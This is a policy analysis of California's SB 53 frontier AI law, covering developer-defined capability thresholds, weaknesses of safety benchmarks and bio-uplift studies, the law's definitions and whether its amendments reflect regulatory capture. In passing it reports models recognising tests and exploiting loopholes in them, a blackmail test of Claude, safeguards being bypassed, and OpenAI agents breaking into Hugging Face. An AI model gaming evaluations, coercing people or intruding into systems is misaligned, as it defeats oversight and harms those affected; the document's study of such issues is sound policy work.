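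The terms that are easiest to measure tend to be the least relevant to harm. An auditor can count computing operations, but a high count is not harmful in itself. "Catastrophic risk" describes the harm directly, but nobody can reliably measure the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Capability thresholds fall between the two, because a test of what a model can do is both a measurement and some evidence of danger. Developers' knowledge could therefore improve the law most on capability thresholds.

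### What developers can add

Developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who know how to interpret them. Ziosi and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Under the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues first outlined, companies publish evidence that legislators can use when they write the next law.

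The same reasoning supports borrowing developers' terms. If California legislators had written their own list of biological tests in 2025, they would have needed information that mostly belonged to the companies, and the list would soon have been out of date. By asking each company to describe its thresholds, they could learn which tests its engineers use. Shared terms also let one report serve both the public and the regulator. A company that ran separate tests for legal purposes might put less effort into them than into the tests it uses to decide on a release.

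A developer's term can also be much more precise than traditional legal language. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide which risks of critical harm were "unreasonable". OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, is a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. If a step of that size took 20 weeks in 2024, the company would reach the threshold when it could make one every four weeks for several months. An auditor could check this against the company's records, although the auditor and the company might disagree about what counts as a generation.

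All these advantages depend on the "verify" half of the approach, where SB 53 is weaker. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act "partial" on transparency but only "vague" on safety and accountability, and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

California is now trying to fill this gap. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law on certifying independent verification organisations. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria applicants must meet. It also asks for advice on having these organisations verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Until the organisations start work, the state will mostly have to rely on companies' own accounts of their results.

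### How precise the frameworks are

Few companies define their thresholds as precisely as OpenAI defined that one. Stelling and colleagues examined the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to at the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, divided into four equally weighted groups, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores, and the study includes a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

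Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Group of criteria | What the group covers | Median score | Score with every best provision |
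|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The group that includes thresholds has the lowest possible score, 39%. The researchers suggest that good methods for this part of the work may not exist yet, whereas companies could adopt governance practices that banks and airlines already use. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Measures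 against loss of control were weaker still, with a median of 6%.

SB 53 makes these documents enforceable but not more precise. The attorney general would find it about as hard to prove that uplift was "meaningful" as to prove that a risk was unreasonable. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

Some companies have made their terms less precise. Google's earlier framework described a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single general definition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed "would" to "may" in several promises between February and August 2025. The study found no clear justification for these changes, though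 a company may have good reasons to make such changes, such as learning that a number was badly chosen.

The scores are limited evidence. The researchers read only the published frameworks, so they could have underrated a company with careful habits and a short document. They gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. They also describe the standard they scored against as an aspiration. The study discloses that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

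Other assessors ranked some of the companies differently. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but they scored 5% and 20% on the website AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than frameworks. A regulator would therefore have to decide what a good framework contains before its grades could mean much.

### Whether the tests predict harm

Even a precise threshold depends on the quality of the test behind it. Developers often test for biological risk by asking a model difficult questions, because this is inexpensive, quick and safe, but legislators are concerned about somebody making a weapon. Two studies published in February 2026 measured different steps between getting an answer and making a weapon, and their results suggest different conclusions.

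*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people without expertise doing biology tasks on a computer, some with language models and others with only ordinary internet access. It reports that access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology problems, average scores were 0.277 with the models and 0.051 without. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups scored about the same.

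The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), describes the largest and longest randomised trial of how much language models help novices with complex biological tasks in a laboratory. It concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps in practice. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A novice may learn sterile technique, or how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily by watching someone than by reading instructions.

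A company with a threshold like OpenAI's High level for biology could cite the computer study to argue that similar models had reached that threshold, or the laboratory study to argue that they had not. SB 53 does not specify which kind of evidence counts. The laboratory study tested models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how well a novice would do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety tests rarely measure how much more people can do with a model than with conventional tools. It proposes testing less often whether a model ever produces dangerous content, and more often whether the model "meaningfully increase[s] the harmful actions users can perform". That second question is close to the purpose of the laws, but answering it requires volunteers, control groups and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. A developer that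 releases a model every few weeks can hardly run a long laboratory trial for each.

Tests can also underestimate danger. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises publishing results only for models with their safeguards on, because these models look safer than they will be once somebody bypasses the safeguards. OpenAI avoided this problem in some tests by using helpful-only versions of o3.

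### Whether results are comparable

A law that covers several companies is more useful if officials can compare the companies' results. Research on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to score models, suggests that officials often cannot. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit in which Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all of 445 capability benchmarks. Some lacked a clear definition of what they measured, and others did not support the conclusions people drew from the scores. Different safety benchmarks also give substantially different results. On many of them, scores rise with a model's general ability, so a model may look safer than its predecessor only because it is more capable.

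*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents and found that the choice of benchmark changed how the models ranked. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each record is safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" outscored five of the models.

This can happen because of how a common measure, the F1 score, is calculated. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It does not count safe records correctly identified as safe. Suppose 60 of 100 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all 60 and gives 40 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.75. A model that catches 42 of the unsafe records and gives only ten false alarms also scores 0.75, although it classifies 72 records correctly and the program only 60. An official who saw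 only the two scores would think the program and the model were equally good.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also found that results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, correlated fairly closely with models' resistance to jailbreaks (0.72 after allowing for general knowledge). But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures partly overlap in what they test.

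The model card was not designed for this kind of comparison. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original format has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments, and does not require developers to link each reported ability to the benchmark, prompts and settings behind the result. Under SB 53, a developer can use a model card as a transparency report, but the law does not add the missing structure.

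Better reporting standards could enter the law without an amendment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If developers generally adopted a standard like STREAM, each large developer would have to explain its approach to using it. But a complete report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes scoring how completely developers document their evaluations, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing. It also warns that a fixed template preserves its designers' choices about what a complete evaluation is.

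A more direct remedy is to require the same tests for every AI company. The advice the Governor of California published in November 2026 proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Common tests would make results easier to compare, though a bad one would give every company the same misleading result.

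### What a yes-or-no category leaves out

A test usually produces a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. Every law with a numerical limit does this, including drink-driving laws. But police know how accurate a breath machine is and can allow for the error, while a developer often has only a few test tasks and no agreed margin of error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of Google's 12 hard cyber challenges. Suppose a company promises new safeguards once a model can solve half of all challenges of this kind, and tests it on 12. Suppose also that the challenges are equally difficult and that success on one does not affect the next.

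- A model that really can solve half of them will solve four or fewer of the 12 about 19% of the time. The company would then wrongly conclude that the model was well below the threshold.
- A model that can really solve only a third will solve six or more about 18% of the time. The company would then add safeguards that its own rule did not require.

If a model scores four out of 12, a careful system card would report the score, the small number of tasks and the possibility that the model is more capable than the score suggests. The legal result is only that the model has not reached the threshold. Under SB 53, the company could summarise the result that way in its transparency report and leave out the rest.

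Caveats can also disappear when legislators use a card as evidence. The California committee that cited Claude's blackmail test did not tell members that the model had been restricted to two choices. The hazard list in Biden's executive order included nothing like OpenAI's warning that ARC had not tested the final GPT-4. A definition cannot hold such caveats, so legislators who want to keep them have to require them separately, in the report that accompanies the result.

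Several thresholds preserve more information about a result than one does, which supports using tiers and early warnings like Google's alert thresholds. A safety margin, which the EU's Code requires, also helps. In the example above, a company that added safeguards at four out of 12 would miss far fewer dangerous models but would add unnecessary safeguards more often. Developers and regulators may reasonably disagree about that tradeoff, because the developer pays for the safeguards and the public bears most of the risk.

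### How the definitions age

California legislators expected some of SB 53's definitions to become outdated. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the clause reproduced in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. These definitions determine who must obey the act. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which determine what the companies must assess and report.

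The clause tells the department what to consider:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition as far as that fits the act's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the act will apply
- how simple the definition is to apply
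- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

These factors favour definitions that are measurable and repeatable. The instruction to keep up with technological developments is meant to make them last. Relevance gets less attention, because the department wants a definition that covers models "at the frontier", and a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models.

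Suppose the department finds that the leading models now use more than 10^27 operations and recommends that figure as the new threshold. The act would no longer cover a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, even though the model's capabilities had not changed. A lower threshold meant to catch efficient models would also cover many harmless ones, so no single number solves both problems.

The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly report in September 2025, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Any change must now pass the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

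That makes the process slow. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. If it reports on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass a bill that September, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California can probably manage such updates, since its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. But it thinks the same arrangement would be inadequate in a federal law, which can take years to change even when most people agree it should.

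The review has produced no published recommendations so far. California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August 2026.

The yearly review did not cover "critical safety incident", the definition that most obviously needed attention in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering a mandatory report, Newsom asked in his September executive order for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Officials had until 16 November to respond, much less time than the yearly review would have taken. But the governor cannot change the definition by order, so that amendment also needs a vote in the Legislature.

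## Who sets the terms of oversight

Developers supplied some of the vocabulary of SB 53. Even an accurate definition can suit the companies being regulated, because whoever supplies it chooses which problems it describes. But whether developers set the terms of their own oversight depends less on vocabulary than on who may check their work and what they lose by breaking the rules.

### Regulatory capture and its milder form

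Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is mostly because a company has more at stake in a rule than any member of the public does. If a rule costs one company $50 million and saves every Californian a little over a dollar, the company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone else will notice the rule.

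Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture in two senses. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, so almost every law would count to some degree. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. SB 53 fits the narrow sense poorly, because a legislature wrote it and AI companies disagreed about whether it should pass.

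In a milder form of regulatory capture, no one pressures officials, but they come to see a problem as the industry describes it because the industry holds most of the information. The economist Willem Buiter called this "cognitive regulatory capture" in 2008, when he accused the US Federal Reserve of absorbing Wall Street's worldview.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) explains why technology regulators are especially exposed to influence from the companies they regulate. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good specialists may not know how users behave or how companies weigh one aim against another, so officials ask the companies. The largest ones can present their own internal practices as "best practices", which rivals with less money or a different design may find hard to follow.

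Dickinson's main example is California's privacy act of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own act before voters could approve the initiative. They relied partly on language from lobbyists, who softened the requirements, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Yet Dickinson accepts that the act meaningfully expanded people's rights, and that industry can influence a law this heavily without anyone acting in bad faith.

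Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence on AI policy. The experts worried about weak or absent regulation, and also about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. Legislation that borrows its vocabulary from developers' system cards could overemphasise some goals in this way even if it weakened none of the developers' legal duties.

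### Telling capture from reliance on expertise

Legislators cannot test frontier models themselves and have to learn about them from others, so a company's term in a statute may show only that legislators learned from that company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry acted to cause the change.

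Four questions turn that standard into something a reader can check against a legislative record.

| Question | Points to ordinary reliance on expertise | Points to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information did officials use? | Several sources, including people with nothing to gain | Mainly the regulated companies' |
| How did the text change after companies objected? | In both directions | Mostly towards fewer duties for those companies, or more for their rivals |
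| What reasons did officials record? | Reasons that outsiders can test | Only that companies had objected |
| What happened when new evidence appeared? | Officials revised the rule | The rule stayed as it was |

Critics can reasonably judge the September amendments to SB 53 against the recommendations that Governor Newsom's expert working group published in June 2025 and the July version of the bill, which legislators based on those recommendations. Neither text is a perfect measure of the public interest, but both predate the amendments, so nobody could have tailored them to fit a later complaint.

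On the first question, the bill does fairly well. The working group drew on evidence from developers' cards and from the history of the tobacco and energy industries. It warned that developers alone were "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", and argued that outside evaluators would notice different problems because they come from a wider range of places and professions. In the July draft's findings, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also recognised that internal research can create "a significant information asymmetry" between companies and the public, so they knew that they depended on the companies for information.

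### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or works closely with its author to pass it. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than 50 supporters, including the state's labour federation, privacy campaigners and parents' groups. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer among them. Nine organisations, mostly trade associations, opposed the bill outright or unless legislators amended it.

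Anthropic told the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It argued that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This public reason is plausible, but the law would also give Anthropic a commercial advantage, because a company that already publishes detailed documents has to change little to comply, while a less open rival has to catch up. The advantage was probably modest, because Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft in its letter as companies with similar practices, and small developers were exempt from most of the duties.

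A bill that unions and parents support may also have backers with a commercial motive. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Both groups wanted bars to close on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold illegal alcohol. But the sponsors of SB 53 had their own reasons for supporting the bill, and they asked for more regulation than the industry's trade associations would accept.

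The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, sent a joint letter after the main September amendments. They thanked the author for changing the level of detail in safety frameworks and for the changes to summaries in transparency reports, which suggests who had wanted those cuts. They still had several requests:

- apply the law according to a model's risk instead of its developer's size
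- allow at least 60 days to correct a violation
- make the 15-day incident deadline more flexible
- drop the requirement to send the state confidential risk summaries every three months

The signed act grants none of these requests. Capture theory predicts requests like the first, since established companies often benefit from rules that burden small rivals. The associations also had a serious argument for that request, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

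OpenAI asked Newsom to treat its signature on the EU's Code of Practice as compliance with California's rules, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules if they are at least as strict, but it has no such provision for European ones. OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who had worked on the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The subpoena was part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, and the company said it wanted to know who was funding Encode.

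### Changes of wording and changes of power

The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table groups them by what they changed.

| What changed | Amendments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | "Safety and security protocols" became "frontier AI frameworks"; "dangerous capabilities" moved into "catastrophic risk" | The new name changed little by itself, but the new definition was narrower |
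| Who must comply | The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million; models below the compute threshold dropped out; the attorney general lost the power to adjust coverage | Fewer companies have the main duties, and only the Legislature can extend them |
| Which risks count | New exemptions for public information, share prices and lawful federal activity | Companies have fewer risks to assess |
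| What outsiders learn | Simpler disclosures; confidential internal-use assessments; some incidents reportable only after actual harm | The public and the state receive less information |
| Who can check | No independent audits; no whistleblower protection for contractors | Companies' accounts of their own work face fewer tests |
| What a violation costs | The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million; honest and reasonable mistakes became exempt from the ban on false statements | Breaking the rules is cheaper |
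| Who else can make rules | State law overrides local regulation of frontier models | Cities and counties cannot fill the gaps |

Only two of the 13 entries include a change of terminology, and legislators also changed duties in both. The companies would have gained almost as much if legislators had kept the name "safety and security protocol" and made every other change. Adopting the companies' preferred name while keeping the audits and the $10 million penalty would have given them very little.

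The clearest loss is the audit requirement, under which auditors would have checked whether a company followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. In July, the committee compared a developer without outside oversight to a student who grades their own exam. It knew there were too few qualified auditors and had already delayed the requirement until 2030, hoping the new profession would grow in the meantime. A shortage of auditors in 2025 therefore does not explain why legislators dropped the requirement altogether. Illinois has since required audits from 2028, two years earlier than California would have.

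Removing contractors from the whistleblower provisions also left outside red-teamers and auditors without the protection that the act gives to certain employees, as the committee pointed out. Suppose a company hires a tester for three weeks, and the tester finds that the company's published risk assessment is false. An employee responsible for managing such risks could report this under the act's protection, but the tester would have to rely on other laws and might lose future contracts.

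The July bill would also have made companies describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and a July amendment would have made developers disclose whether they could fully shut down a model under their control. The signed act's list of subjects for a framework includes neither requirement.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. SB 1047 had capped some penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Those penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

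Companies had won their largest concession before the July draft existed. The Carnegie Endowment noted that month that SB 53 and similar bills in other states had all abandoned SB 1047's approach to developer liability, partly because it had been so controversial. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied against SB 1047. Counting only the changes made from July to September therefore understates how far California had moved from its first proposal.

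*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. The committee's account supports this, and mostly gives no reason for the changes beyond the opponents' concerns. The record therefore leans towards capture on the second and third questions in the first table.

There is also evidence on the other side. The 8 July version required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol, while the signed act adds the words "comply with", which make clear that a company must follow what it publishes. Legislators also added a yearly review of each framework. They were negotiating with Governor Newsom as well as with companies. He had vetoed SB 1047, and another veto would have left supporters with no law, so legislators may have given up the audits to get his signature and not because the industry's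 arguments had convinced them.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Newsom signed a law on certifying independent verifiers and asked for proposals to widen incident reporting. A thoroughly captured government would probably not have done either. But it took a serious incident to reopen these questions, and the broader reporting duty is still only a proposal.

### The revenue figure from Anthropic

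The revenue threshold in the July amendments came directly from a developer. The bill originally identified large developers only by the computing power they used. To spare small start-ups, its author agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in revenue, which the committee described as "recently referenced by Anthropic" and traced to a proposal the company had published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing.

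The working group had advised against thresholds based on company size, cautioning that they could miss small developers with powerful models and include large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The trade associations quoted this warning in their September letter but did not mention that the group had also supported independent assessments, which legislators had just removed from the bill.

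Legislators thus chose a developer's suggestion over their experts' advice. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the revenue threshold exempted other companies and gave Anthropic no obvious relief. Anthropic had also suggested an alternative test of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which legislators did not adopt. In September they raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee gives no source for the new figure.

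### Harms outside the shared vocabulary

The committee's September analysis surveys a much wider range of dangers before it explains what SB 53 covers. It names bias, privacy violations and displaced workers among the risks that "have already had real-world impacts". It also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly used chatbots to change the minds of people on Reddit. The act is mainly about widespread harm by malicious users and loss of human control, risks that the analysis calls "less-established".

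Developers' system cards do not explain that choice. OpenAI's GPT-4 card had headings for all five of the harms below, none of which, in its usual form, is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 53 attaches its main duties to the companies' safety frameworks, which were much narrower.

| Harm | Heading in the GPT-4 card | Other law that applies in California |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Employment discrimination law |
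| Effects on workers | Economic impacts | Notice of mass layoffs, whatever their cause |
| Loss of privacy | Privacy | The privacy act of 2018 |
| Persuasion | Disinformation and influence operations | Laws on deceptive AI in elections, two of which a federal judge struck down in August 2025 |
| Overreliance | Overreliance | A law requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI |

Eight California members of Congress raised this objection in a 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. They complained that the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical dangers while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and workplace displacement. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told The New Republic that this was "bad-faith whataboutism". The magazine credits the letter for the veto, but Newsom's stated reasons only partly overlapped with it. He wrote that SB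 1047 ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it overlooked small, specialised models.

*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) makes a related case from the political right, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone.

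Supporters of SB 53 reply that other laws already cover many of these harms. This is partly true, but those laws often apply to whoever uses the model. If an employer screens applicants with a chatbot that marks down older people, the employer may be liable for discrimination, but SB 53 does not require the developer to have tested for that bias or to tell the employer about it. The employer might first learn of the problem from a voluntary section of the system card or from an applicant's lawsuit.

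General law can also apply directly to developers. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the product. A court can decide that case without any law on frontier models. But unlike a duty to assess and disclose before release, a lawsuit comes after the harm.

Adding the missing harms to a frontier law could weaken existing legal rights. Ball left algorithmic bias out of his proposal to give developers legal protection in exchange for private oversight, but said policymakers could include it. In that case, he wrote, developers would also need protection from liability under civil rights law. People facing discrimination might then lose a right to sue developers that had been certified. SB 53 contains no such exchange, so a legislature could add a duty to report on bias without weakening anyone's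 existing rights.

Some of the bill's sponsors and supporters, who work mainly on catastrophic risk, shared the industry's preference for a narrow focus. Unions and privacy groups backed the bill even though it left out their main concerns. The focus did benefit companies, because they had already written policies on the covered risks and had promised much less about the others.

### Movement between companies and policy bodies

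Several people who shaped California's policy have since changed jobs. Ziosi and colleagues disclose moves by contributors to their study, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was one of the three leaders of the state working group and is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and two others to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety research. According to the study's notes, each of them finished their work on it before moving.

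Fei-Fei Li, another leader of the working group, runs an AI start-up that Andreessen Horowitz has backed, according to The New Republic. The third leader, Jennifer Chayes, is a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

These facts do not show why people wrote what they did. Few people understand both frontier AI and public policy, so the same names would recur in any case. Dal Bó's review still treats such moves as a possible channel of influence, since an agency that hires from industry gains expertise but may also acquire the industry's assumptions. Better evidence of influence would be a change in someone's position around the time of a job offer, or an official handling reports from a former employer.

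Californians would find it hard to obtain that second kind of evidence. Companies' risk summaries and incident reports are confidential for good security reasons, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether officials treat companies evenly.

### Outside checks and critics of state regulation

The best argument against the capture interpretation is that SB 53 gave the state power over documents that companies had controlled alone. Companies still decide what to promise. Later laws and bills address this weakness with audits, verifiers and minimum standards. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms, investigating companies' safety protocols and legal compliance. The coalition supported SB 53, and its interest in audits shows that at least one of the bill's allies wanted more than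 disclosure.

Some writers who are wary of heavy regulation still accept laws that let companies describe their own practices. In his October 2026 report for AEI, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, such laws are a sensible response to uncertainty and not necessarily a result of regulatory capture. The argument is more convincing for technical methods, which may be obsolete within a year, than for the size of penalties or the protection of whistleblowers, which better models do not make out of date.

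Other sceptics object to states acting at all. A post on a Yale Journal on Regulation blog compares AI laws with California's rules on pig farming. Farmers can build separate pens for the Californian market, but training a second frontier model for one state would cost about a billion dollars. One state's rules could therefore determine what people everywhere can use. This is a strong objection to a law on how developers train models, but SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents, which they can do without changing the model.

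Dickinson prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, because companies have less opportunity to shape rules that apply to everyone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives this view some support, since the attorney general based it on unfair competition and public nuisance. But a court needs evidence of what a company knew and promised, and compulsory disclosure can supply it. Dickinson's claim that the alternative to existing law is "whatever Google might wish the law to be" is also overstated in the case of SB 53, which trade associations still opposed a few weeks before Newsom signed it.

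A federal law could settle many of these disputes at once, so lobbyists have more to gain from influencing it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' claim that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable numbers of deaths. Leaders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have funded a political action committee with more than $100 million to fight regulation, according to The New Republic. Spending on that scale can affect which laws pass, regardless of how they are worded.

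Smaller groups can still influence a bill if they have people who understand it. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers found provisions in recent California bills that were written as if one company controls a product from start to finish. Open-source projects often do not work that way, and the developers persuaded legislators to change the text without abandoning its safety aims. But Slater warns of a "capacity gap" because this work takes both technical and legal expertise. A large AI company can assign staff to every bill that affects it, while a tenants' union or a small software project may not hear about a definition until it is law.
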